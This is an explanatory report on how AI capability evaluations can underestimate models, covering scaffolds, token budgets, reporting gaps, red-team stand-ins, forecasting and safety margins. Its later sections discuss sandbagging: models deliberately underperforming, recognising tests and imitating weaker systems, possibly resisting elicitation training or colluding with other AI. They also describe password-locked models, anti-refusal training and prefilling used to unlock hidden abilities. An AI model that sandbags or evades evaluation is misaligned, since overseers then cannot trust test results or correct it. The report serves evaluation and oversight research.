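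Claude Code and Codex had some disadvantages in this test, partly because their developers built them for users who check in on the work. GPT-5 sometimes ended a run by offering further help, though no user was present. METR also described its own connections to the two tools as unpolished, and thought that better prompting could moderately improve the tools' results.

METR's and Starace's findings are compatible because they tested different things. METR compared one well-developed scaffold with another. According to Starace, METR had earlier spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of its models. Starace used an unmodified default ReAct scaffold, which did badly with Opus on difficult questions. It seems that a poor scaffold can hide much of a model's capability, while the choice between two good ones may matter little. A regulator reading an old assessment would want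 to know which kind of scaffold the tester used and how much work went into it.

Some reported score gaps may be noise. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by 27 points on a 15-task test, a difference of four tasks. None of the differences between the best and worst scaffolds was statistically significant, and repeating an identical run could shift the score by half as much as changing the scaffold did.

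### Rankings and safety scores

Models may keep the same ranking even when their scores change with the scaffold. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, examined eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. Scores from one scaffold predicted scores from another poorly, but the ranking of the models stayed stable. A stable ranking helps a customer choose between two models, but it is less useful to a regulator, because a capability threshold is a fixed level and every model in the ranking could be above it.

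On some benchmarks, the ranking of models also changes with the scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistent model rankings were across scaffolds, on a scale where 1 would be perfect agreement. The estimates ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, although the lower estimate is very uncertain. The choice of scaffold also affected which tasks a model solved, even where it made little difference to the average score. So even if a model gets the same overall score with two scaffolds, only one of them may enable it to do a task that worries a regulator.

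Scaffolds had less effect, on average, on scores in safety tests, which measure what a model tends to do. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) scored 60,112 responses from six models on tests of bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). ReAct and a multi-agent scaffold each changed the combined score by less than one point. A third scaffold, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points.

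The drop occurred partly because map-reduce, which splits a question into pieces and hands them to copies of the model, usually stripped out the multiple-choice options. The copies then answered an open question, and a final step converted their answers into a choice. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that changing the question format alone, with no scaffold, moved scores by about 5 to 20 points. The two formats also used different scoring methods, so these shifts reflect measurement and don't show that the models became more or less safe.

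The averages hide large effects in opposite directions. With map-reduce, Opus 4.6 did 17 points worse on the sycophancy test, while Llama 4 did 19 points better on the same questions. A small average effect therefore doesn't mean that the effect on a particular model is small, and Gringras recommends testing each configuration separately. The tests covered fairly mild harms, so the results may not apply to behaviour such as deception by an autonomous agent.

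### Raising the token budget

Evaluators usually stop an agent after a fixed number of tokens or actions to keep tests affordable and easier to compare. For a long time these limits did little harm, because models lost track of long tasks or failed to recover from mistakes, so extra tokens mostly added cost. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security testing company Irregular, reported that this had changed for hacking tasks with models released since November 2025.

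UK AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt and used compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a long record with a summary so that the model can keep working. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as ones the models couldn't do.

At the 50-million limit, the runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which an ordinary attacker could afford. An evaluator's expense comes from running many tasks several times each.

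Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling of the tokens added about the same number of percentage points. If $S(B_0)$ is the success rate at a budget $B_0$ and $b$ is the gain per doubling, then at a larger budget $B$

$$S(B) = S(B_0) + b \log_2\left(\frac{B}{B_0}\right)$$

UK AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase, or about 4.6 doublings, so if every doubling adds the same amount, each adds about 5.4 points. If a regulator had set the capability threshold at 20%, the model would test below it at 2 million tokens and cross it at about 14 million. Gaining another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. This pattern can't continue indefinitely, since success rates can't exceed 100% and many curves flatten much earlier.

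A limit on tokens does not affect all tasks equally. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later analysis, compared how long tasks take skilled people with the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve them. It used 78 hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. The relationship was approximately a power law,

$$T \propto h^{\alpha}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens, $h$ is the time a person would need and the exponent $\alpha$ is between about 0.7 and 1. If $\alpha$ is 1, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times the tokens. Short tasks finish well inside the limit, while the longest ones run out before the agent could have completed them. Since the longest tasks are usually the ones of most concern, a cap removes the evidence where an evaluator most needs it.

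For example, a simulated network attack called The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. That is 1.5 million tokens per hour of human work. At the same rate, a limit of 2.5 million tokens would cut off tasks that take an expert longer than about an hour and 40 minutes.

UK AISI used a limit of 2.5 million tokens for its earlier estimates of the cyber time horizon, which it defines as the length of task a model completes 80% of the time. For the best recent models, the estimate is roughly 2 hours at that budget and roughly 14 hours at 50 million tokens. With the same weights, a twentyfold increase in budget made the horizon about seven times longer. At 1.5 million tokens per hour of task length, 50 million would be enough for tasks of about 33 hours. This rough comparison suggests that the budget was the main constraint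 at 2.5 million tokens, and that the models' own mistakes had begun to matter more at 50 million.

The budget also changes how fast AI seems to be improving. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* had estimated in February 2026 that the horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, down from 8 months in its estimate the previous November. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both exceeded that trend. For models released over the past year, the later analysis found a trend about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A 60% steeper slope divides the doubling time by 1.6, so a horizon that appeared to double every eight months with the smaller budget would double every five with the larger one. The two trends diverge because newer models make better use of a large budget, so a test with a fixed small budget misses more of each new model's ability than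 of the previous one's.

### Where more tokens help and where they don't

Long runs may help more on hacking tasks than on other tasks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five further benchmarks to check other fields. The researchers used a ReAct scaffold with compaction and let the models submit answers repeatedly. The table compares the budgets that published tests usually allow with much larger ones.

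| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks by typed command) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
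| HealthBench, hard version (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. The gains on the two software benchmarks were small, but testers already allow large budgets for them, which left less room for improvement, and the TerminalBench budget rose by little more than a third. Starting from a lower budget, UK AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on these two benchmarks by about 25%.

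HealthBench is a clearer case of extra tokens not helping. Increasing the token budget more than 600-fold barely improved results, and all six models stopped improving within the usual limit. UK AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying an exploit. A model giving medical advice in a conversation gets no such feedback. McFadyen and colleagues add that the scaffold or the automated grader could also have caused the plateau, so a different set-up might still reveal more capability.

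Whether a cap is hiding something can be tested. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score $y$ at the full budget $B$ with the score at half of it:

$$g = \frac{y(B) - y(B/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

Here $g$ is the number of points the model would gain from a tenfold increase in tokens if the latest rate of improvement continued. They call a curve flat when $g$ is below 1. By that standard, all ten models that UK AISI tested on its shorter hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even those results are lower bounds.

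The gain from a larger token budget also depends on whether the model gets feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 15.5 points from the larger budget when the software marked each submission right or wrong, and 8.3 when it didn't. Testing with feedback is realistic for some kinds of misuse, though it may seem too generous, because an attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked.

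Evaluators can also split the budget into several short runs instead of one long one. On HealthBench, using ten runs and counting the best answer raised the pass rate from 50% to 78%, where a pass is a score above the median. So the plateau seen in long runs does not apply to repeated attempts. But a user would need a way to recognise the best answer, and models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

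Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget. Three of the most recent did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long run. Many short attempts drew out GPT-4o's abilities effectively in 2024, but an evaluator who still relied on them could now underestimate the strongest models.

Even within security work, the benefit of a larger budget depends on the task. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets raised scores on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, but brought no meaningful improvement on a benchmark in which agents investigate attacks as defenders. METR's test of Claude Code with four times the tokens also shows that a larger budget doesn't always help on software tasks. A rule that every test must use 50 million tokens would waste money in some fields and set the budget too low in others.

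McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods and one scaffold. They describe their results as a conservative lower bound on what more computation can achieve. They recommend that evaluators publish the whole curve of performance against computing budget, especially when a score will inform a safety decision.

### How papers report test conditions

Few researchers publish enough detail for a reader to apply any of this to an old result. *Frontier Lag*, which Gringras also co-wrote, audits 18,574 papers published between 2022 and early 2026 that test named language models in fields such as medicine, law and programming. A language model extracted the details, and the full text was available for about a quarter of the papers.

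Among the papers with full text, 72% described their prompting strategy. Where the model could use tools, only 5.6% stated whether it had access to them. Where it had a reasoning mode, 21% of the full texts and 2.2% of the abstracts said whether the mode was on. Only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.2%) disclosed every setting that applied to their model. Yet about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than the models tested.

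Small omissions could add up. *Frontier Lag* gives a hypothetical example in which nine aspects of a test set-up each preserve 95% of a model's performance. If their effects are independent, the test captures

$$0.95^9 \approx 0.63$$

of what the model can do. Real effects overlap, and a large token budget can partly make up for a weak scaffold, so this is an illustration and not an estimate of a typical loss.

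The audit also found that papers tend to test outdated models. The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time, on an index where GPT-5 scores 150. That is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap grew by about 4 points a year. This gap is between different models, so it is not an elicitation gap, but it can also lead readers to underestimate what AI can do.

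The size of that gap is uncertain because only 18% of the full texts give a testing date. For most papers, the audit assumed a date 180 days before publication. Among papers that gave a date and could be scored, the median gap was only 3.5 points.

The audit covers academic papers, which may differ from the safety tests that developers and governments run, but in those tests too, according to UK AISI, only some organisations report their token and time limits. A regulator who doesn't know the scaffold, tools and budget behind an old score can't rerun the test to find out whether a new technique has raised the model's performance or the later tester allowed more tokens. Reporting is improving slowly, with the share of papers disclosing every applicable setting rising from 0.6% in 2023 to 3% in early 2026.

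## Why can evaluators not find the strongest technique in advance?

Even if a tester records every setting and allows a generous token budget, someone might still find a better technique a year later. Nobody can list all the techniques that might work, and testers have much less time than users. Some techniques depend on tools or models that don't exist yet, and a model may perform below its ability during the test. More testing time helps with only some of these problems.

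### An open-ended search

Suppose an agent's set-up involves eight choices, such as the wording of its instructions and how it keeps notes, with five options for each. That gives $5^8$ = 390,625 possible set-ups. A run in UK AISI's long hacking tests cost about $10, so trying every set-up once on a single task would cost about $3.9 million. One try each still wouldn't reliably distinguish a set-up that works half the time from one that never works.

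Evaluators change one or two things at a time and keep what helps. This can miss options that only help in combination. Human experience is also a poor guide to which options to try. Redwood Research points out that on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents run the scoring program about eight times as often as human experts do. A tester who made the agents work like the experts might lower the agents' scores.

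Users collectively try many more techniques than testers. If testers try $n$ techniques and users later try $N$, all drawn at random from the same pool, then each is equally likely to be the best. The chance that users find the best one is

$$\frac{N}{n+N}$$

If testers try 100 techniques and users try 10,000, and each is equally likely to be the strongest, there is a 99% chance that users find the strongest one. The improvement may still be small. If scores across techniques follow a bell curve, the best of 10,000 beats the best of 100 by only about 1.3 standard deviations on average. But chain-of-thought prompting more than tripled PaLM's score on GSM8K, which looks more like the result of finding a new kind of technique than of trying more of the existing kinds.

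Some elicitation gaps exist because testers lacked time. Turtayev and colleagues needed only a few weeks to get much better results from GPT-4o on hacking exercises, so earlier evaluators could probably have done the same. But staff are scarce. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's limited capacity means it measures some models long after release and skips others.

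Some elicitation techniques need components that do not exist when a model is evaluated, but this explains fewer past surprises than one might expect. Anyone with access to GPT-3 in 2020 could have typed "Let's think step by step", and Medprompt only combined existing methods. However, Palisade Research's best hacking agent used o1-preview for planning, so nobody outside OpenAI could have built it before that model came out. A newer model can also write better training examples for an older one. An evaluator testing the strongest model available cannot use a stronger one to write them, but a user may be able to a year later.

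### A test team in place of the feared user

For many decisions, a tester doesn't need the best technique. In Redwood Research's analysis of when elicitation can limit risk, a developer finds the most that the people it is worried about could get out of a model by having a red team stand in for them. Redwood Research calls this stand-in a "bounding adversary", meaning it is at least as dangerous as the people it replaces.

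Its example is a red team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists. The team probably outnumbers all the terrorists who would try, and each member is probably more skilled. If the team can't get the model to help with an attack, the terrorists probably can't either. Judging the test then mostly means comparing the two groups' labour and skill.

Let $s(e)$ again be the model's success rate under elicitation procedure $e$. Let $R$ be the set of procedures the red team tries, and $E_t$ the set that the feared users could apply at time $t$. The test gives a valid upper limit for those users if

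$$\max_{e \in R} s(e) \ge \max_{e \in E_t} s(e)$$

The inequality can hold even if neither set contains the strongest technique that exists.

If the model and everything around it stay the same throughout a deployment, $E_t$ doesn't change, and a limit that was valid on the day of the test remains valid. Otherwise, $E_t$ grows as researchers publish better scaffolds and training methods, while $R$ still contains only what the team tried. The terrorists can copy the new methods instead of inventing them. Redwood Research concludes that a developer probably can't build a stand-in for "the entirety of the ML [machine learning] research community".

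It suggests treating a changing deployment as a series of fixed ones and repeating the test as methods improve. The red team can read the same papers as the terrorists, so it should outperform them each time. Repeating the test, like withdrawing a model, works only while the weights are secure.

Even then, the argument has gaps. Between tests, an attacker could copy a new method that the red team has not yet tried. Headcount is also a crude measure of skill, since one attacker with years of experience in a relevant laboratory might ask better questions than 100 contractors. A developer who uses the argument should therefore say which users the red team represents and why the team is stronger than those users.

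### When a model holds back

Redwood Research's other aim is to limit what a model might do of its own accord. This requires a stand-in for the model, usually a version prepared so that it performs at least as well in the test as the original might in use.

The easier method is to prompt a helpful-only version of the model. That works for a general aversion to dangerous topics, because the aversion affects many tasks and helpful-only training is likely to remove it. But sandbagging could be much narrower. If a model underperformed only on the few tests that decided its release, general training might never affect that behaviour.

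Sandbagging on a narrow set of tasks would be easier to notice, because a very low score would stand out against the model's other abilities. If a model sandbagged broadly, developers could remove the behavior more easily, because they constantly train models to do better. Redwood Research thinks this dilemma makes sandbagging difficult in some cases. It is less of an obstacle to sandbagging on abilities that nobody knows how to predict, such as fooling a monitor that reads a model's internal signals.

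When the essay appeared, Redwood Research thought language models could barely reason about deceiving a tester and could not do so reliably. That judgement is now out of date. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from a joint project of UK AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, cites studies in which frontier models recognised that they were being tested and imitated weaker systems. Taylor and colleagues still thought basic monitoring would probably catch a current model that sandbagged.

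An ability can also stay hidden when the model isn't trying to hide it. Developers sometimes try to train dangerous knowledge out of a model but only suppress it. A dishonest company could also train a model to fail a regulator's test. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) compares this to Volkswagen hiding its cars' emissions.

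The stronger remedy is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task, then test it on similar tasks. Redwood Research describes how this can fail. A developer collects ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five. If the model sandbags only on a task in the second group, such as colluding with another AI system, the training may not stop the sandbagging, and a low score on that task is weak evidence that the model can't do it. A sufficiently capable model might also resist training meant to elicit its abilities.

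### Abilities hidden on purpose

Elicitation methods are hard to compare on ordinary models because nobody knows how much ability is left to find. Greenblatt and colleagues got round this by hiding abilities themselves. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. If $x$ is a question and $p$ the password, the training data were

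$$D = \{(x,\; y_{\text{weak}})\} \cup \{(p + x + p,\; y_{\text{strong}})\}$$

where $y_{\text{weak}}$ and $y_{\text{strong}}$ are answers from the weak and strong models. The experimenters could then try to recover the hidden ability without the password and compare the result with the score the password gave.

A model can have an ability without showing it. Greenblatt and colleagues say a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, asking a model to translate French words as a professional would is reasonable, but pasting in a French dictionary is not.

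The main experiments tested models of about 7 billion parameters on four tasks: writing code, solving maths problems, explaining errors in code, and answering multiple-choice questions. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorise.

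The quality of the examples mattered more than the number. Locked models trained on examples from Llama 7B, a fairly weak model, did better than Llama 7B itself but often fell well short of their performance with the password, however many examples they got. Greenblatt and colleagues noted that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3. Anthropic had fine-tuned the model on examples from an earlier Claude, so the tests may have missed some of the newer model's ability. If nobody can yet write good examples of a dangerous task, fine-tuning may underestimate what a model can do.

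Training on 512 examples from one subject usually restored the models' locked abilities in the other subjects too, even when each subject had its own password. Training on a subject that had never been locked was much less effective. A tester may therefore not need examples of every dangerous task, but examples from a safe subject are a poor substitute.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried training without good examples. In each of 50 rounds of one method, the model answered 640 problems, software marked the answers, and the researchers trained the model on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden ability in writing code and explaining errors, provided some of the locked model's answers were right at the start. It worked less well in maths when the model was imitating a 1-billion-parameter system, because the model gave too few correct answers to learn from. A test that relies on this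 kind of training can therefore miss an ability that the model almost never shows by chance.

*The Elicitation Game* used circuit-breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing on chosen inputs, to hide the programming skills of the models that proved hardest to unlock. Only training recovered those skills, and two kinds worked: fine-tuning on the task and anti-refusal training, which teaches a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Prompting was enough on multiple-choice questions about weapons of mass destruction. The methods used there included prefilling, in which testers write the first words of the model's answer, and combinations of techniques did better than single ones. The researchers recommended fine-tuning wherever testers have the access to do it.

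Fine-tuning probably did best because it changes the part of the model that suppresses the ability. A prompt has to get past the suppression every time, and the tester must guess which words will do it. A training example that gives a good answer without the password directly contradicts the rule the model has learned, so a few examples can be enough to undo it. Redwood Research similarly argues that very few examples can remove refusals because the rule behind them is so simple.

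This advantage could come from how researchers make locked models. Fine-tuning often changes a model only superficially, so a lock added by fine-tuning may be unusually easy to remove. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with small models (18 million parameters) that learned to apply sequences of simple functions to numbers. Models trained with the lock from the start took two to four times as many examples to unlock as those locked afterwards. But they could still be unlocked, which suggests that the main result doesn't depend entirely on a shallow lock.

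These experiments only weakly resemble most historical surprises, though. GPT-3 struggled with arithmetic because it lacked room to write down intermediate results, not because of a hidden rule that could be unlocked. Greenblatt and colleagues say their method tests whether a technique finds what some prompt could reveal, and doesn't cover further gains from tools and scaffolds. The experiments are good evidence about models that hold back, but provide little evidence about techniques that nobody has invented. They also can't show whether a model has ability beyond what the password reveals, because the experimenters have no higher level of performance to compare it with.

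### Catching a model that holds back

In these experiments the researchers knew which models had a hidden ability. Taylor and colleagues tested whether people could identify such models without being told, in a game between two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five versions of Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt met a secret condition. The other three were harmless but were given odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to cause false alarms. The blue team had to decide which versions were underperforming and which were harmless.

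In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal signals, but it could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly labelling all three harmless models as sandbaggers.

In the second phase, with another 80 person-hours, the team could fine-tune the models on up to 16 example answers from Claude Opus 4.1, a stronger model. Training on a single correct example from the relevant test restored full performance in every sandbagging model. The team still classified only two of the five correctly, because training sometimes improved the harmless models too.

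The poor detection score matters less for measuring a capability than for judging whether a model can be trusted. If fine-tuning on one example raises a score from 40% to 70%, the evaluator should use 70%, whether the model was hiding the ability or the first prompt was bad. (Fine-tuning on many examples could raise the score by teaching the model something new.) A regulator investigating deceit by a developer or a model would need to know whether the model was hiding the ability.

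Training a model on tests where it had not underperformed did not reveal abilities hidden on other tests, which is the problem in Redwood Research's example of ten tasks. Anti-refusal training also failed, though it had worked on programming problems in *The Elicitation Game*, perhaps because that project hid abilities in a different way. An evaluator can't know in advance which way applies to a real model.

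More time might not have helped the blue team. After the game, both teams tried further methods, this time knowing the answers. Some looked promising, but Taylor and colleagues found no strong evidence that they would have changed the result. They also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags without being trained to, and that ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate how often detection works. They recommend fine-tuning on examples from the test itself, whether or not anyone suspects sandbagging.

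### Can a test ever set an upper limit?

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can establish lower limits on a model's capabilities but not upper ones, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited the best possible performance. They cite the Naptime scaffold's results with GPT-4 Turbo as one example.

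Apart from the difficulty of finding the right technique, Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model can learn during use from what it reads in its prompt. A model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task might look safe in a test, then pick up the missing skills from material a user supplies. They don't think more thorough testing can solve these problems as long as evaluators judge capabilities from observed behaviour.

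This is right if an upper limit has to cover every possible technique, but it is too strong as a claim about evidence. Nobody has proved that no scaffold could make GPT-2 dangerous, yet years of failed attempts to elicit strong capabilities from it give us good reason to think none could. Such failures are stronger evidence when many skilled people have tried different methods.

For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart accept that a weaker limit would be enough. Evaluators need only consider abilities that people can elicit, so in principle a test works if the evaluators are better than the likely attackers at finding dangerous uses. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs with few resources, which is close to Redwood Research's argument about lone-wolf terrorists. Many release decisions need no more than that. For example, a company deciding whether to offer the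 public a model on its own servers could learn a lot from a limit that covers people without specialist skills, as long as it keeps testing.

People disagree about how often real tests meet this condition. Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 missed important threats or failed to draw out the models' full abilities. They also doubted that any evaluator could match a hostile government, whose abilities are secret.

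Evaluators have some advantages over attackers, such as access to helpful-only versions and permission to fine-tune. Those advantages disappear if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them, so a limit that depends on the tester having better access is reliable only while the company keeps the weights secure. Barnett and Thiergart noted that experts already believed a determined state could steal the weights of the most advanced models.

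A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, might also use its abilities better on its own than any human tester could. Fine-tuning may not get the model to perform as well in tests, since nobody can write examples of an attack that no person has thought of. An approval that covers autonomous behaviour therefore needs evidence besides a failed attempt at elicitation.

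### Tasks that are harder to score

Most of the techniques in these experiments were easy to compare because software could mark the answers. Software can less often mark the work that now matters most. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities needed to automate AI research are also getting harder to measure.

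One cause is the length of the tasks. Most tasks in METR's original set took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so METR has had to build longer ones as models improved. Paying several experts to spend days on each task is expensive. Most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

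Time horizons are uncertain when the estimates of how long tasks take people are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results under different assumptions. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model with a measured horizon of 10 hours could then have a true horizon of about 4 to 23 hours. If a regulator had set a threshold at 20 hours, the model could already be above it without any new technique. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10%.

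METR also added tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers found none of the designs useful. However, newer models such as Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

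These results could reflect weak ability or weak elicitation, and it is hard to tell which on tasks like these, where people have to judge the answers. Greenblatt could have GPT-4o write about 8,000 programs per ARC-AGI puzzle because a computer checked them. METR's staff couldn't read 8,000 evaluation designs, let alone do so for every prompt and scaffold. Training a model on its own best answers has the same limit, since someone has to decide which answers are best.

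Scores on tasks that software can mark may also overstate what a model can do elsewhere. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI found its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original set. A regulator who uses such a score to judge research ability could therefore underestimate it, because a better technique might raise the score, or overestimate it, because the model might do worse on work that software cannot mark.

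## Can later gains be forecast and covered by a safety margin?

If testers can't find the strongest technique before approval, a regulator can still allow for it. Davidson and colleagues proposed that protective measures, such as limits on deployment, should start at a capability level below the one thought dangerous. An approved model could then improve for a while without becoming dangerous.

One way to add a safety margin is to make the test trigger protections early. Davidson and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and treated the threshold as reached if the model passed half of the tasks. A model at that level would still fail most of its attempts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) suggests a similar buffer of about one order of magnitude for rules based on training compute. If a regulator thought that models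 trained with $10^{26}$ operations could be dangerous, the rule would start at about $10^{25}$.

Tenfold is a round number and doesn't come from a forecast. Companies can be just as vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 25% on this point, partly because it mentioned a "safety buffer" without explaining which enhancements or forecasts the buffer was based on.

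### What the margin has to cover

A safety margin requires a scale that measures how far a model is from the threshold. Percentage scores are awkward for this because they stop at 100, whereas a time horizon can keep growing. The test also needs tasks of the right difficulty. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful* (2025) recommends testing at the critical level and within a margin of it, and agreeing on the threshold before anyone sees the results.

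The regulator then has to estimate how much the model could gain and how wrong that estimate might be. Suppose a test measures a time horizon $m$ and the threshold is $T$. An approval lasting $t$ months is sound if

$$m \times A \times G(t) \times k \le T$$

The required margin is $A \times G(t) \times k$, where $A$ is the gain already available on the day of approval from methods the tester didn't use, $G(t)$ is the gain from techniques that appear during the approval period, and $k$ allows for error.

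### Adding up past techniques

The most direct attempt to estimate $G(t)$ is *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a March 2024 write-up by Lifland, Becker and Campos, researchers at Qallys and the risk assessment group SaferAI. They asked how much a released model improves as people add techniques invented later.

They collected compute-equivalent gains for about 20 techniques published between 2020 and October 2023. Since papers tend to report the tests on which a technique does best, they lowered most of the gains to a guess for an "average task". For example, they put the gain from teaching a model to browse the web at 20 on question answering but 8 on the average task.

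Lifland and colleagues allowed for overlap between similar techniques by raising the smaller gain to a power between 0 and 1 before multiplying. The tools known by late 2021 had a combined gain of about 9. Toolformer had a gain of 7 but did much the same job, so they gave its gain an exponent of 0.3, for a total of $9 \times 7^{0.3} \approx 16$.

They then sorted the totals for five categories of technique from largest ($C_0$) to smallest ($C_4$) and combined them:

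$$C_0 \times C_1^{M} \times C_2^{M^2} \times C_3^{M^3} \times C_4^{M^4}$$

They chose $M = 0.6$ by judgement. A line fitted to the totals over time rose about tenfold a year. Other values of $M$ they considered defensible, from 0.3 to 0.8, gave growth of between fourfold and fortyfold a year.

The choice of $M$ matters so much because the category totals are large. By October 2023 they were 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16. With these totals, the formula gives a combined gain of about 1,200 if $M$ is 0.3, about 45,000 if it is 0.6 and about 2.4 million if it is 0.8.

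Lifland and colleagues said the tenfold figure involved guesswork and asked readers not to take it too seriously. Newer techniques often use more computation, which inflates the trend, while techniques they missed would make it too low. They guessed that these errors roughly cancelled. In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025), Lifland listed the estimate again and advised taking it "very lightly".

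At face value, a gain of tenfold a year would use up the buffer suggested in *Training Compute Thresholds* in 12 months. The buffer would last 20 months at the low end of the range, fourfold a year, and 7 months at the high end, fortyfold. But nobody knows how to convert a compute-equivalent gain into hours of time horizon, so the estimate can't be used as $G(t)$ for a test like UK AISI's. Lifland and colleagues recommended that future work measure performance directly, on tests relevant to dangerous capabilities.

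### Forecasting scores with weak and strong elicitation

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast benchmark scores in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They first used a model's release date to predict its general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. They then used an S-shaped curve to predict benchmark scores from that rating. In tests on past data from 38 models, the method's typical error for the best models was about 10 percentage points.

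The elicitation gap was much larger than that. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed about 33% when run in a simple agent with three tools and a 2-million-token limit. The same model fixed 62.2% with the best public scaffold known to use it. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation.

| Benchmark | Low elicitation, January 2026 | High elicitation, January 2026 | 90% reached, low | 90% reached, high |
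|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | January 2028 | March 2026 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | June 2027 | December 2026 |

On SWE-bench Verified, a tester who uses weak elicitation gets results almost two years behind those of the best scaffolds. The gap on Cybench is only six months, but Pimpale and colleagues think this is because far less work had gone into eliciting performance on it. A small gap between ordinary and best results may therefore mean only that few people have tried to improve the best ones.

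They warned that the forecasts might be too low because nearly all the data predated reasoning models and the method ignored gains from test-time compute. Later evidence suggests they were right. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress clearly accelerated on several measures at about the time reasoning models appeared in 2024, though mostly in programming and mathematics. More recently, in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, a researcher now at METR wrote that software engineering forecasts made on 14 January 2026 felt "much too conservative" a month later.

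These are indirect checks on Pimpale and colleagues' figures. A leaderboard score from January 2026 could test only their high forecast. To test the low one, someone would have to run their simple agent on the models available at that date. The forecasts also describe whichever model is best at a given time, so they don't show how much a particular approved model will gain.

### Looking six months ahead

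METR forecasts only a short time ahead. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated that the model could complete half of tasks that take humans 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then forecast how far OpenAI's models might advance in the next six months.

METR resampled its past results many times. Each sample gave a starting horizon and a growth rate, which METR used to project future horizons. It also moved the starting date back, in case OpenAI had been using equally capable models internally before the release. For each future date, METR took the 97.5th percentile of the projections as the worst case. For April 2026, this was 13 hours 25 minutes, five times the measured horizon.

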